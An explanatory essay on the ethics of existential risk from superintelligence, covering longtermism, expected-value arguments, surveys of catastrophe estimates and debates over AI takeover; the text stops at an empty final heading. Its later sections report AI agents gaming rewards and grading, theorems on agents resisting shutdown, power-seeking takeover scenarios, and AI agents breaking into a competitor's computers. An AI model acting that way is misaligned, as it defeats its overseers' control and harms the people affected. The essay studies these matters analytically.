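# The ethics of existential risk from superintelligence

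## What existential risk means and why superintelligence changes the question

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will permanently lose most of what its future could have been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present meaning in the early 2000s, and a branch of ethics has since developed around the claim that preventing such a loss deserves exceptional priority. Asteroid impacts and nuclear war were the familiar examples. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of intellectual work, has since become central to the subject. Several companies are trying to build it, and it differs from the older dangers in some morally important ways.

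### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to bring Earth-originating intelligent life to an early end or to destroy its potential for a good future in a way that is both permanent and drastic. If the threatened event happens, it is an existential catastrophe. The words "permanent" and "drastic" exclude most of history's disasters, though excluded events can still be serious. A world war, or a tyranny that falls after ten years, can kill tens of millions of people and still leave later generations able to recover. A lasting but slight worsening of the world's institutions is permanent without being drastic.

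Either human extinction or existential catastrophe could happen without the other. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical essay from the research organization Forethought, describes cases in which humans survive an existential catastrophe. In one, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the whole world. In another, a superintelligent AI takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps the human species in existence, much as humans have conserved giant pandas. The people in that world might live quite comfortably, but they would have no say in its future.

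The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" opens the opposite gap. Suppose that humans died out and left successors, biological or digital, whose civilization was as good as anything humans could have built. Humanity would be extinct, and by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe would have occurred. (Whether AI minds could be successors of that kind depends partly on whether they can have wellbeing at all, and philosophers disagree about that.)

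Existential catastrophe is therefore an evaluative concept. A biologist can establish that a species has died out, but identifying an existential catastrophe requires judging that the future that came about is drastically worse than the futures that were open before. Two people could agree on every fact about the panda world and still disagree about how much had gone wrong there, because they have different views about what makes a future good.

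### The concepts behind the priority claim

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. One well-known axiology, the total view, ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing they contain. An axiology alone is not enough to decide how to act under uncertainty, so philosophers usually supplement it with expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value, counted in lives, as the certainty of saving 100.

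Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions made today. Bostrom's Maxipok rule, a rule of thumb for anyone pursuing the impartial good, is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

Much of the disagreement about these views comes from whether people take an impersonal or a person-affecting perspective. From an impersonal perspective, a happy life makes the world better even if that person would never have existed had we chosen differently. From a person-affecting perspective, wellbeing matters only, or mainly, for people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Extinction looks terrible from both perspectives, but from the impersonal one most of the loss is the future generations who would never live, whereas from the person-affecting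 one it is mainly the deaths of people already alive.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. An AI is misaligned when the goals it pursues differ from those its developers meant it to have. People can usually notice misalignment in a weak system and retrain it or switch it off, but a superintelligence might be able to prevent that. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. It says that nobody should deploy one without being able to "robustly align and control" it, and that this requires more technical work. Alignment in this narrow sense would not rule out catastrophe, because an AI that faithfully served a would-be world dictator could help bring about the permanent tyranny just described.

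### How close superintelligence looks in late 2026

AI already does a good deal of AI research. The limit of that trend is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that the company had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned, full recursive self-improvement. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour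 research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

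Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The group's forecasts have swung widely. Its December 2025 model centered on July 2034 for superintelligence, which the Japanese technology editor Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, considered more realistic than the group's earlier dates. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was moving the forecasts earlier again. The biggest reason for November's jump was METR's assessment, so the forecast and the assessment are hardly independent evidence. Still,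 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The exact year matters less to the ethical question than it might seem, because even if these forecasts turned out to be a decade too early, superintelligence would still arrive within the lifetimes of most people now living.

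### What accessible superintelligence changes

The older debate focused on dangers that were unlikely to strike in any one lifetime. An asteroid large enough to end civilization could hit this century, but the odds are very small, so the case for giving such risks exceptional priority relied on the enormous number of people who might live later. Anyone who doubted that merely possible people count morally could reject that case. Superintelligence brings the danger within the lifetimes of people who already exist. A parent who never thinks about the year 3000 may still care a great deal about a catastrophe in the 2030s. The argument for caution can therefore rest on ordinary moral concern for living people, but preventing such a catastrophe then has to be weighed against addressing other things that kill them, such as poverty and disease.

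Deflecting an asteroid would take money and effort, but it would not deprive anyone of lifesaving treatment. Delaying superintelligence might, because superintelligence could itself save and greatly extend lives. Anthropic anticipates enormous good in science and healthcare from AI that can build itself, alongside a greater risk of losing control. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help solve alignment and build defenses against dangerous AI, and more capable systems might well reduce other threats too. Developing superintelligence is therefore both a source of risk and a possible protection from it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes the resulting choice between accelerating AI to cure disease and reach abundance as fast as possible, and slowing down and investing in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Hurrying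 could kill everyone, even though it might also save people who would die waiting for a cure.

Advanced AI might also cause lock-in, in which some values, institutions or distribution of power become effectively permanent. In the past, empires fell and official creeds lost their believers, so people living under bad arrangements could hope that their descendants would escape them. *Beyond Existential Risk* names a handover of control from humans to AI as one moment when lock-in could happen, and suggests that a world government or the division of resources in space could become fixed soon afterwards. Lock-in matters even if no catastrophe occurs, because a civilization could survive the arrival of superintelligence and settle permanently into a state that was tolerable but far worse than it might have been. Bostrom's definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe unless the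 shortfall was drastic.

Superintelligence might also lead to new kinds of beings that deserve moral concern. Software is easy to copy, so if some computer-based minds had wellbeing, they could come to vastly outnumber humans and might experience most of the future's happiness or suffering. An asteroid threatens a population that everyone already agrees counts morally, but the size and moral standing of the population affected by AI are uncertain and depend partly on what people decide to build.

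These changes favor different policies. People with no interest in the far future have a reason to fear AI because the danger is near, but they also have a reason to want it soon because it might bring cures. Someone who worries about permanent tyranny may distrust a powerful world authority that others want for safety.

### The argument as a product

The case for giving priority to existential risk multiplies three quantities. Let *r* be the probability of existential catastrophe if people make no further effort to prevent it. Let *f* be the fraction of that probability that some particular effort would remove, and let *V* be the difference in value between a world that avoids the catastrophe and one that does not. The expected benefit of the effort is then

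*r* × *f* × *V*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10% and a research program would remove one hundredth of it. The chance of catastrophe falls by 0.1 percentage points, to 9.9%, so the program is worth one thousandth of *V*. Whether that is a lot depends on the size of *V*, on which moral theories differ enormously. On the total view, *V* includes the wellbeing of everyone who would ever live in the surviving civilization, while on a strict person-affecting view it is little more than what people already living stand to lose.

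An error in any factor carries over to the result. If nobody knows how to make the outcome safer, *f* is zero, and so is the result, however large *V* is. *f* can be negative, since a well-meant effort might speed up the technology it was supposed to make safe. *V* can also be negative, if the future after survival would contain more misery than good. *V* also depends on later risks, because a civilization that survives the arrival of superintelligence may perish from something else a century later, and the more likely that is, the less there is to gain by surviving now.

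The simple product also leaves something out. It counts the benefit of making survival more likely and ignores any benefit from making the surviving future better. *Beyond Existential Risk* supplies the fuller accounting. Write P₀ for the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the people deciding waste the time or money they control, and K₀ for the expected value of the future given that catastrophe is avoided. Write P₁ and K₁ for the same quantities if they take some action instead. With the value of a catastrophic future set at zero, the action's expected benefit is

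(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The left-hand term is the three-part product in other symbols, with P₁ − P₀ standing for *r* × *f* and K₀ for *V*. The right-hand term is the gain or loss from changing how good the future will be if we survive. For an asteroid, this term is close to zero, because deflecting it decides whether there will be a future but barely affects how good that future will be. Decisions about superintelligence can affect both terms. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, raising it to 91% is worth 1% of K₀. Leaving it at 90% and making the surviving future 2% better is worth 1.8% of K₀.

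## The argument that reducing existential risk comes first

The argument depends mostly on *V*, the value of avoiding catastrophe, in the product *r* × *f* × *V*. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for thinking that people underestimate *V*. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He expects most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, which accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is very much greater.

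Parfit thought that killing the last 1% of humanity would be much worse than killing the other 99%, because survivors could rebuild. A war that killed 99% of today's population would leave about 80 million people. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so killing the survivors too would also prevent almost all of the history that might have followed. Utilitarians would count the lost happiness. Parfit thought that people who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world could reach the same verdict, because most of what humanity might achieve in those areas lies ahead. The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover. If they never rebuilt, the war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the further loss from total extinction would seem much smaller.

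### Whether ordinary people agree

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Parfit's comparison on about 2,300 members of the public and Oxford students. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the cause of the catastrophe unspecified, and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction.

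Some participants saw only this plain version. Others read about zebras instead of humans, or about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them. Another version included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences. In a "utopia" version, humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world better "in every conceivable way". Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, recruited through effective altruism channels and groups concerned with that risk. The table shows the share who thought the step to extinction was bigger.

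| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focus on the victims and neglect the long run. The reminder's effect supports this explanation, because one short paragraph about the long run doubled the share in both public samples, but at least half of each sample remained unpersuaded. The utopia version got large majorities by stipulating that the future would be superb, which critics of the argument doubt.

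People can think extinction would be terrible without thinking that preventing it should come first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of one US sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another US sample had to rank it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the first sample, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but the median threshold for making its prevention the top priority was 30%. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change people's priorities. These findings don't refute Parfit, but they do mean that defenders of the priority claim need an argument and can't simply appeal to common sense.

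### Why risk outweighs delay

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) begins with what looks like an argument for settling space quickly, since stars are burning energy that could support people. The local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10¹³ stars, and if each could sustain 10¹⁰ people, about 10²³ could be alive at once. With lifespans of about a century, or 3 × 10⁹ seconds, every second's delay in settling the region forgoes some 3 × 10¹³ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10¹⁴. If computers could run human-like minds, he puts the figure at 10²⁹ a second. On the total view, these missing lives are a loss because each would have added its happiness to the sum.

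Yet the same assumptions favor patience. Delay removes only the beginning of a future that might last billions of years, whereas an existential catastrophe removes nearly all of it. Suppose that the settled future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout. Starting ten million years late would lose 1% of its value, as much as cutting the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point would gain. A ten-year delay would lose only one part in 100 million, so it would be worth accepting if it reduced the risk by more than one millionth of a percentage point. (People who care mainly about those alive today would give those ten years far more weight.) Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be priorities "one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians.

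The numbers in "Astronomical Waste" depend on settling space, which many people find too speculative. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, therefore also offered a calculation that leaves out both space and digital minds. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years = 10¹⁸ years of life

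10¹⁸ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Cutting the risk by that much is therefore worth, in expectation,

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

That is 100 million lives for a change too small for anyone to detect, such as from a 10% risk to 9.999999%.

A population of a billion is a modest assumption, since Earth already holds eight times as many people. It is much less modest to assume that humanity will last the full billion years once it escapes the present danger. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated, partly because they neglect the risks of later centuries.

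The calculation also gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend this in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, arguing that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. Most moral philosophers agree, but the result depends heavily on this assumption. If the value of wellbeing shrank by 1% for each year from the present, the billion-year future would be worth about 10⁹ present lives instead of 10¹⁶, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would be worth ten lives.

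### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The rule of thumb that follows from this reasoning, called maxipok, is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, explained the purpose of such a rule by analogy with chess. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by simple features such as which pieces remain and how safe the king is. Altruists can't calculate the effects of their acts over billions of years either, so they are meant to judge those acts by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

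Bostrom chose that score because he sees the human condition as only temporarily stable. Over a long enough period, he thinks, civilization will either go extinct, which is irreversible, or reach technological maturity and spread through space, after which it would be very hard to destroy. If nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, the probability of a good one would be almost the only thing worth improving. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and rejects it, partly because different groups might divide the future's resources and use them for very different ends.

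### The case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the good that money can do for the far future, which they define as starting about a century after the decision, with the most it can do now. Their benchmark for the near term is antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. If some other use of the money does far more expected good in the far future without harming people in the near term, the best options overall are those that are best for the far future.

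The value of reducing existential risk depends on how many people will live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, counting digital beings with moral status like ours. Their reason is that even a small chance of settling the galaxy adds an enormous number to the expected total. They also run the calculation with 10¹⁸, and with 10¹⁴ for readers who rule out digital minds and people living beyond Earth. The table shows their estimates of lives saved, or benefits of equal value, per $100.

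| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴ people, only work on AI risk is expected to save more lives per dollar than distributing bednets. The AI estimate assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or 10⁻¹² for each $100, and multiplying by 10¹⁴ gives an expected 100 lives saved per $100. Greaves and MacAskill regard both inputs as conservative but admit that no hard quantitative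 evidence supports them. The evidence on asteroids is much better, but at this population estimate bednets would be expected to save far more lives per dollar than asteroid work. So a reader who distrusts the larger population estimates can accept the argument only by relying heavily on guesses about AI.

The figures also describe the opportunities of 2021, when the only major foundation focusing on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill say that this neglect is crucial to their argument, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal view from an expansive one. Standard arguments establish the minimal view, which concerns a few risks and a few kinds of decision. The expansive view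 is that the far future should dominate nearly every choice, even after decades of heavy investment.

Greaves and MacAskill calculate with the total view but deny that their conclusion depends on it. Many person-affecting views give little weight to preventing extinction for the sake of future generations. But superintelligence might lead to a bad future with a large population. A dictator could use it to rule a vast population permanently, or a misaligned AI could take over and create an enormous workforce of digital minds capable of suffering. Making such futures less likely, or improving life in them, is good on most views about population, because a large population will exist either way. It could be good even if the average future life were not worth living.

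This reply is strong, but it changes the conclusion. It supports shaping the far future, including by preventing permanent tyranny, but gives much less support to Parfit's claim about the last 1%. Someone who accepts it might fund work on AI while seeing no special reason, beyond the lives of people now on Earth, to deflect an asteroid. The reply also doesn't persuade people who hold certain person-affecting theories, on which any two futures containing different people are impossible to compare, though Greaves and MacAskill think this makes those theories implausible.

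### From the best outcome to a duty

Even if reducing existential risk would do the most good, it might not be anyone's duty. But Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and the choice violates no serious moral constraint, such as the ban on torture. They think decisions about charitable giving and careers often meet these conditions.

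Some philosophers reply that tiny benefits to very many people cannot add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the examples of voting and fighting in the Second World War, which may be obligatory even though one person's contribution makes almost no difference to anyone in particular. They concede that neither example involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, which is arguably what a donor does in choosing AI research over bednets. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* considers another difficulty, the non-identity problem. Acts that affect the distant future also change who will be born, so it is often hard to name anyone whom a worse choice would wrong. Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also changes who will be born, yet governments clearly ought to limit climate change.

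Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, looks for reasons to reduce existential risk that don't depend on adding up future happiness, chiefly in the chapter *Existential risk*. People alive today inherited their languages, medicine and institutions from thousands of generations. They can't return the benefit to those generations, but they can pass it on. Extinction would prevent this and leave past wrongs forever unrepaired. Ord also suggests judging humanity's virtues and vices as if it were a single person. A teenager who risked the next sixty years for a few months' excitement would be reckless, and a civilization that risks its whole future for quick gains similarly lacks prudence and patience. Finally, Ord considers humanity's possible cosmic significance. If Earth holds the only intelligent life in the reachable universe, human extinction might leave nobody able to understand the universe or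 act morally within it.

These considerations can appeal to people who doubt that creating happy lives makes the world better. They are harder to use for setting priorities, because nobody knows how to weigh a debt to one's ancestors against the good done by buying bednets. Superintelligence also complicates the cosmic argument. After an asteroid impact the universe might contain no intelligence at all, but an AI that wiped out humanity would itself be intelligent and might spread to other stars. Whether anything of cosmic importance had been lost would depend on what that AI was like and what it did.

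### What the argument has to assume

The classic case for putting existential risk first, applied to superintelligence, needs something like the following premises.

1. Superintelligence has a real chance of causing an existential catastrophe. People who distrust the forecasts dispute this.
2. People can deliberately lower that chance, without hastening the danger by mistake.
3. A civilization that survives will probably last a very long time. High risks in later centuries would make that unlikely.
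4. Future wellbeing counts as much as present wellbeing, and adding happy people makes the world better. Strict person-affecting views deny the claim about adding people.
5. The future that humanity would otherwise have is good overall, and far better than what a catastrophe would leave. Pessimists expect it to contain more misery than happiness, and some philosophers think that AI successors might flourish in our place.
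6. Expected value is the right guide even when the chance of making a difference is minute. Critics of fanaticism disagree.
7. The effects of present choices will persist. This is obvious for extinction but contestable for institutions and values, which later generations might change.
8. No other way of improving the long-run future does comparable good. Maxipok needs this premise, and anyone who thinks that surviving futures vary greatly in value has reason to reject it.
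9. The stakes create a duty that outweighs competing claims. Living people may object that delay would cost them cures, that present harms are more urgent, or that nobody asked for their consent.

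## How far estimates of AI catastrophe, and of our effect on it, can be trusted

In their calculation for AI, Greaves and MacAskill guessed the chance of a catastrophe this century, which they put at 0.1%, and how far money could reduce it. Many AI researchers now give a chance a hundred times as high. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count, and these figures come from arguments about how AI systems would behave and from the judgment of people who know the field.

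### The argument from power-seeking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a much-discussed version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It has six steps, all meant to happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
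4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave these steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. Their product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The product is very sensitive to the inputs. Powerful agents look much more feasible now than in 2021, and treating the first two steps as certain doubles the product to about 10%. If steps 3 and 5 then go from 40% to 80%, the product rises to about 40%.

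Steps 3 and 4 usually rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Whether an AI's goal is to cure cancer or to make paperclips, it will get further if it has money and computers and nobody can switch it off. So an AI might seek power even if nobody gave it power as a goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usefulness of power for many goals doesn't show that many intelligent agents would pursue it, let alone that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on that last claim. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

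Defenders usually reply that a badly trained AI might lack such values. Researchers have many small examples of training going wrong. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another, meant to learn to open chests with keys, instead collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems and that language models understand morality much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumors to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

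That is rather weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action in conversation and do something else in the middle of a task. In the summer of 2026, 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a competitor's computers to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Those agents were far more capable than the one with the bucket. Still, Thorstad can fairly say that no known failure, including this one, comes close to disempowering humanity.

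Some researchers have tried to prove the point mathematically. Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, showed that in a simplified model, most possible sets of goals give an agent reason to keep its options open, and therefore to avoid shutdown. Roughly, if an agent is equally likely to favor any of 1,000 outcomes, and being switched off is one of them, 999 of the 1,000 give it a reason to stay on. Thorstad replies that counting possible goals reveals little about which goals training will produce. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding more crimes to the list doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can never leave. By the same method, most agents would choose to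 go there. He argues that either this prediction is right and the danger has an easy fix, or it is silly and we should also doubt the prediction that AI would resist shutdown.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) responds to Thorstad's earlier work on these theorems with a partial defense. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that agents with unknown goals tend to choose it in some situations. In others, neither option offers more power. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a 50% chance and leaves the others at one in six each. The agent should choose the second option if only one outcome has any value for it, and the first if only one outcome is bad.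 An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals therefore can't predict which option it will choose.

Near-absolute power is different, because it would let an agent achieve almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts more if some AI has a good chance of near-total control, and much less if AIs must compete with many other powers, as people do now. He doesn't try to show that alignment is hard or that training will produce dangerous goals.

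So the disagreement is now mostly about training, which the theorems don't model. Thorstad has shown only that the leading arguments fail to establish that catastrophic power-seeking is likely, which doesn't show that it is unlikely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that this risk is large or that it doesn't exist. Even if Thorstad is right, people could still use obedient AI to seize power or design a pathogen.

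### What surveys and forecasting panels found

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the newest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

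Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023 to take its survey. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less at those venues than they used to. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

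Respondents' answers could also depend on the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes got similar answers. The median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. That is reassuring, but the same researchers were inconsistent about dates. In the newest round, their median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while for the automation of every occupation it was 2098.

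The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that the answers depend heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is no more than a capable assistant by then, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probabilities.

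| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario's 10% matches the AI Impacts median, but the two figures concern different events. The panel would count an AI-designed plague that killed a billion people, even if the survivors recovered completely, but not a bloodless, permanent takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that even a process capable of devastating the world's institutions would need a further mechanism to kill all the survivors. So we can't simply use the panel's figure as *r*, the probability of existential catastrophe.

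We also can't average the two rows without knowing how likely each scenario is. The panel's organizers once appeared to give a probability for rapid progress, 23%. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, pointed out that this was the share of the panel that experts predicted would later say the rapid scenario best matched reality, and the institute corrected its report.

Other recent surveys use looser definitions or smaller samples. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports on 272 international experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of these, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The study counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, according to *New paper*, a summary of it. A single hurricane can cost that much, so the result is less alarming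 than it sounds beside the other surveys. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is this century, and more than four in ten put the chance at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* More of them chose malicious use than misalignment as the main danger of the next ten years.

When the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60–80%. Others called the risk low, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that still others thought too little is known to give an estimate.

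These estimates depend heavily on who gives them. Before the talks at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered a question very similar to the one AI Impacts had asked, and their average answer was 50.5%. People who work on AI safety often chose the job because they were already worried about AI. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions two higher figures, about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. These two figures aren't comparable, because Irving gave no time limit in the statement cited and Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Conversely, people who expect AI to go well may be more likely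 to become AI researchers.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied much less than those of human experts. But the models were trained on human writing, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### Takeover soon, or slower change

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he went further and spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports his reasoning that training rewards models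 for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His worry is thus about the goals that training produces, which is where Thorstad thinks the case is weakest.

The same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, defended a quite different outlook. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the prospect of automated AI research. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they don't assume that automated research must end in superintelligence. They want institutional reform and more work on making society resilient.

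Optimists and pessimists about AI both care whether humanity goes extinct. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that the two sides differed on existential risk mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. That gives some hope that evidence will narrow their disagreement. For instance, Kapoor and colleagues will look more credible if AI agents automate most research at the leading companies and the effects of these agents still spread slowly. But three years without a catastrophe wouldn't prove that Christiano had been wrong to call the risk high.

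### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

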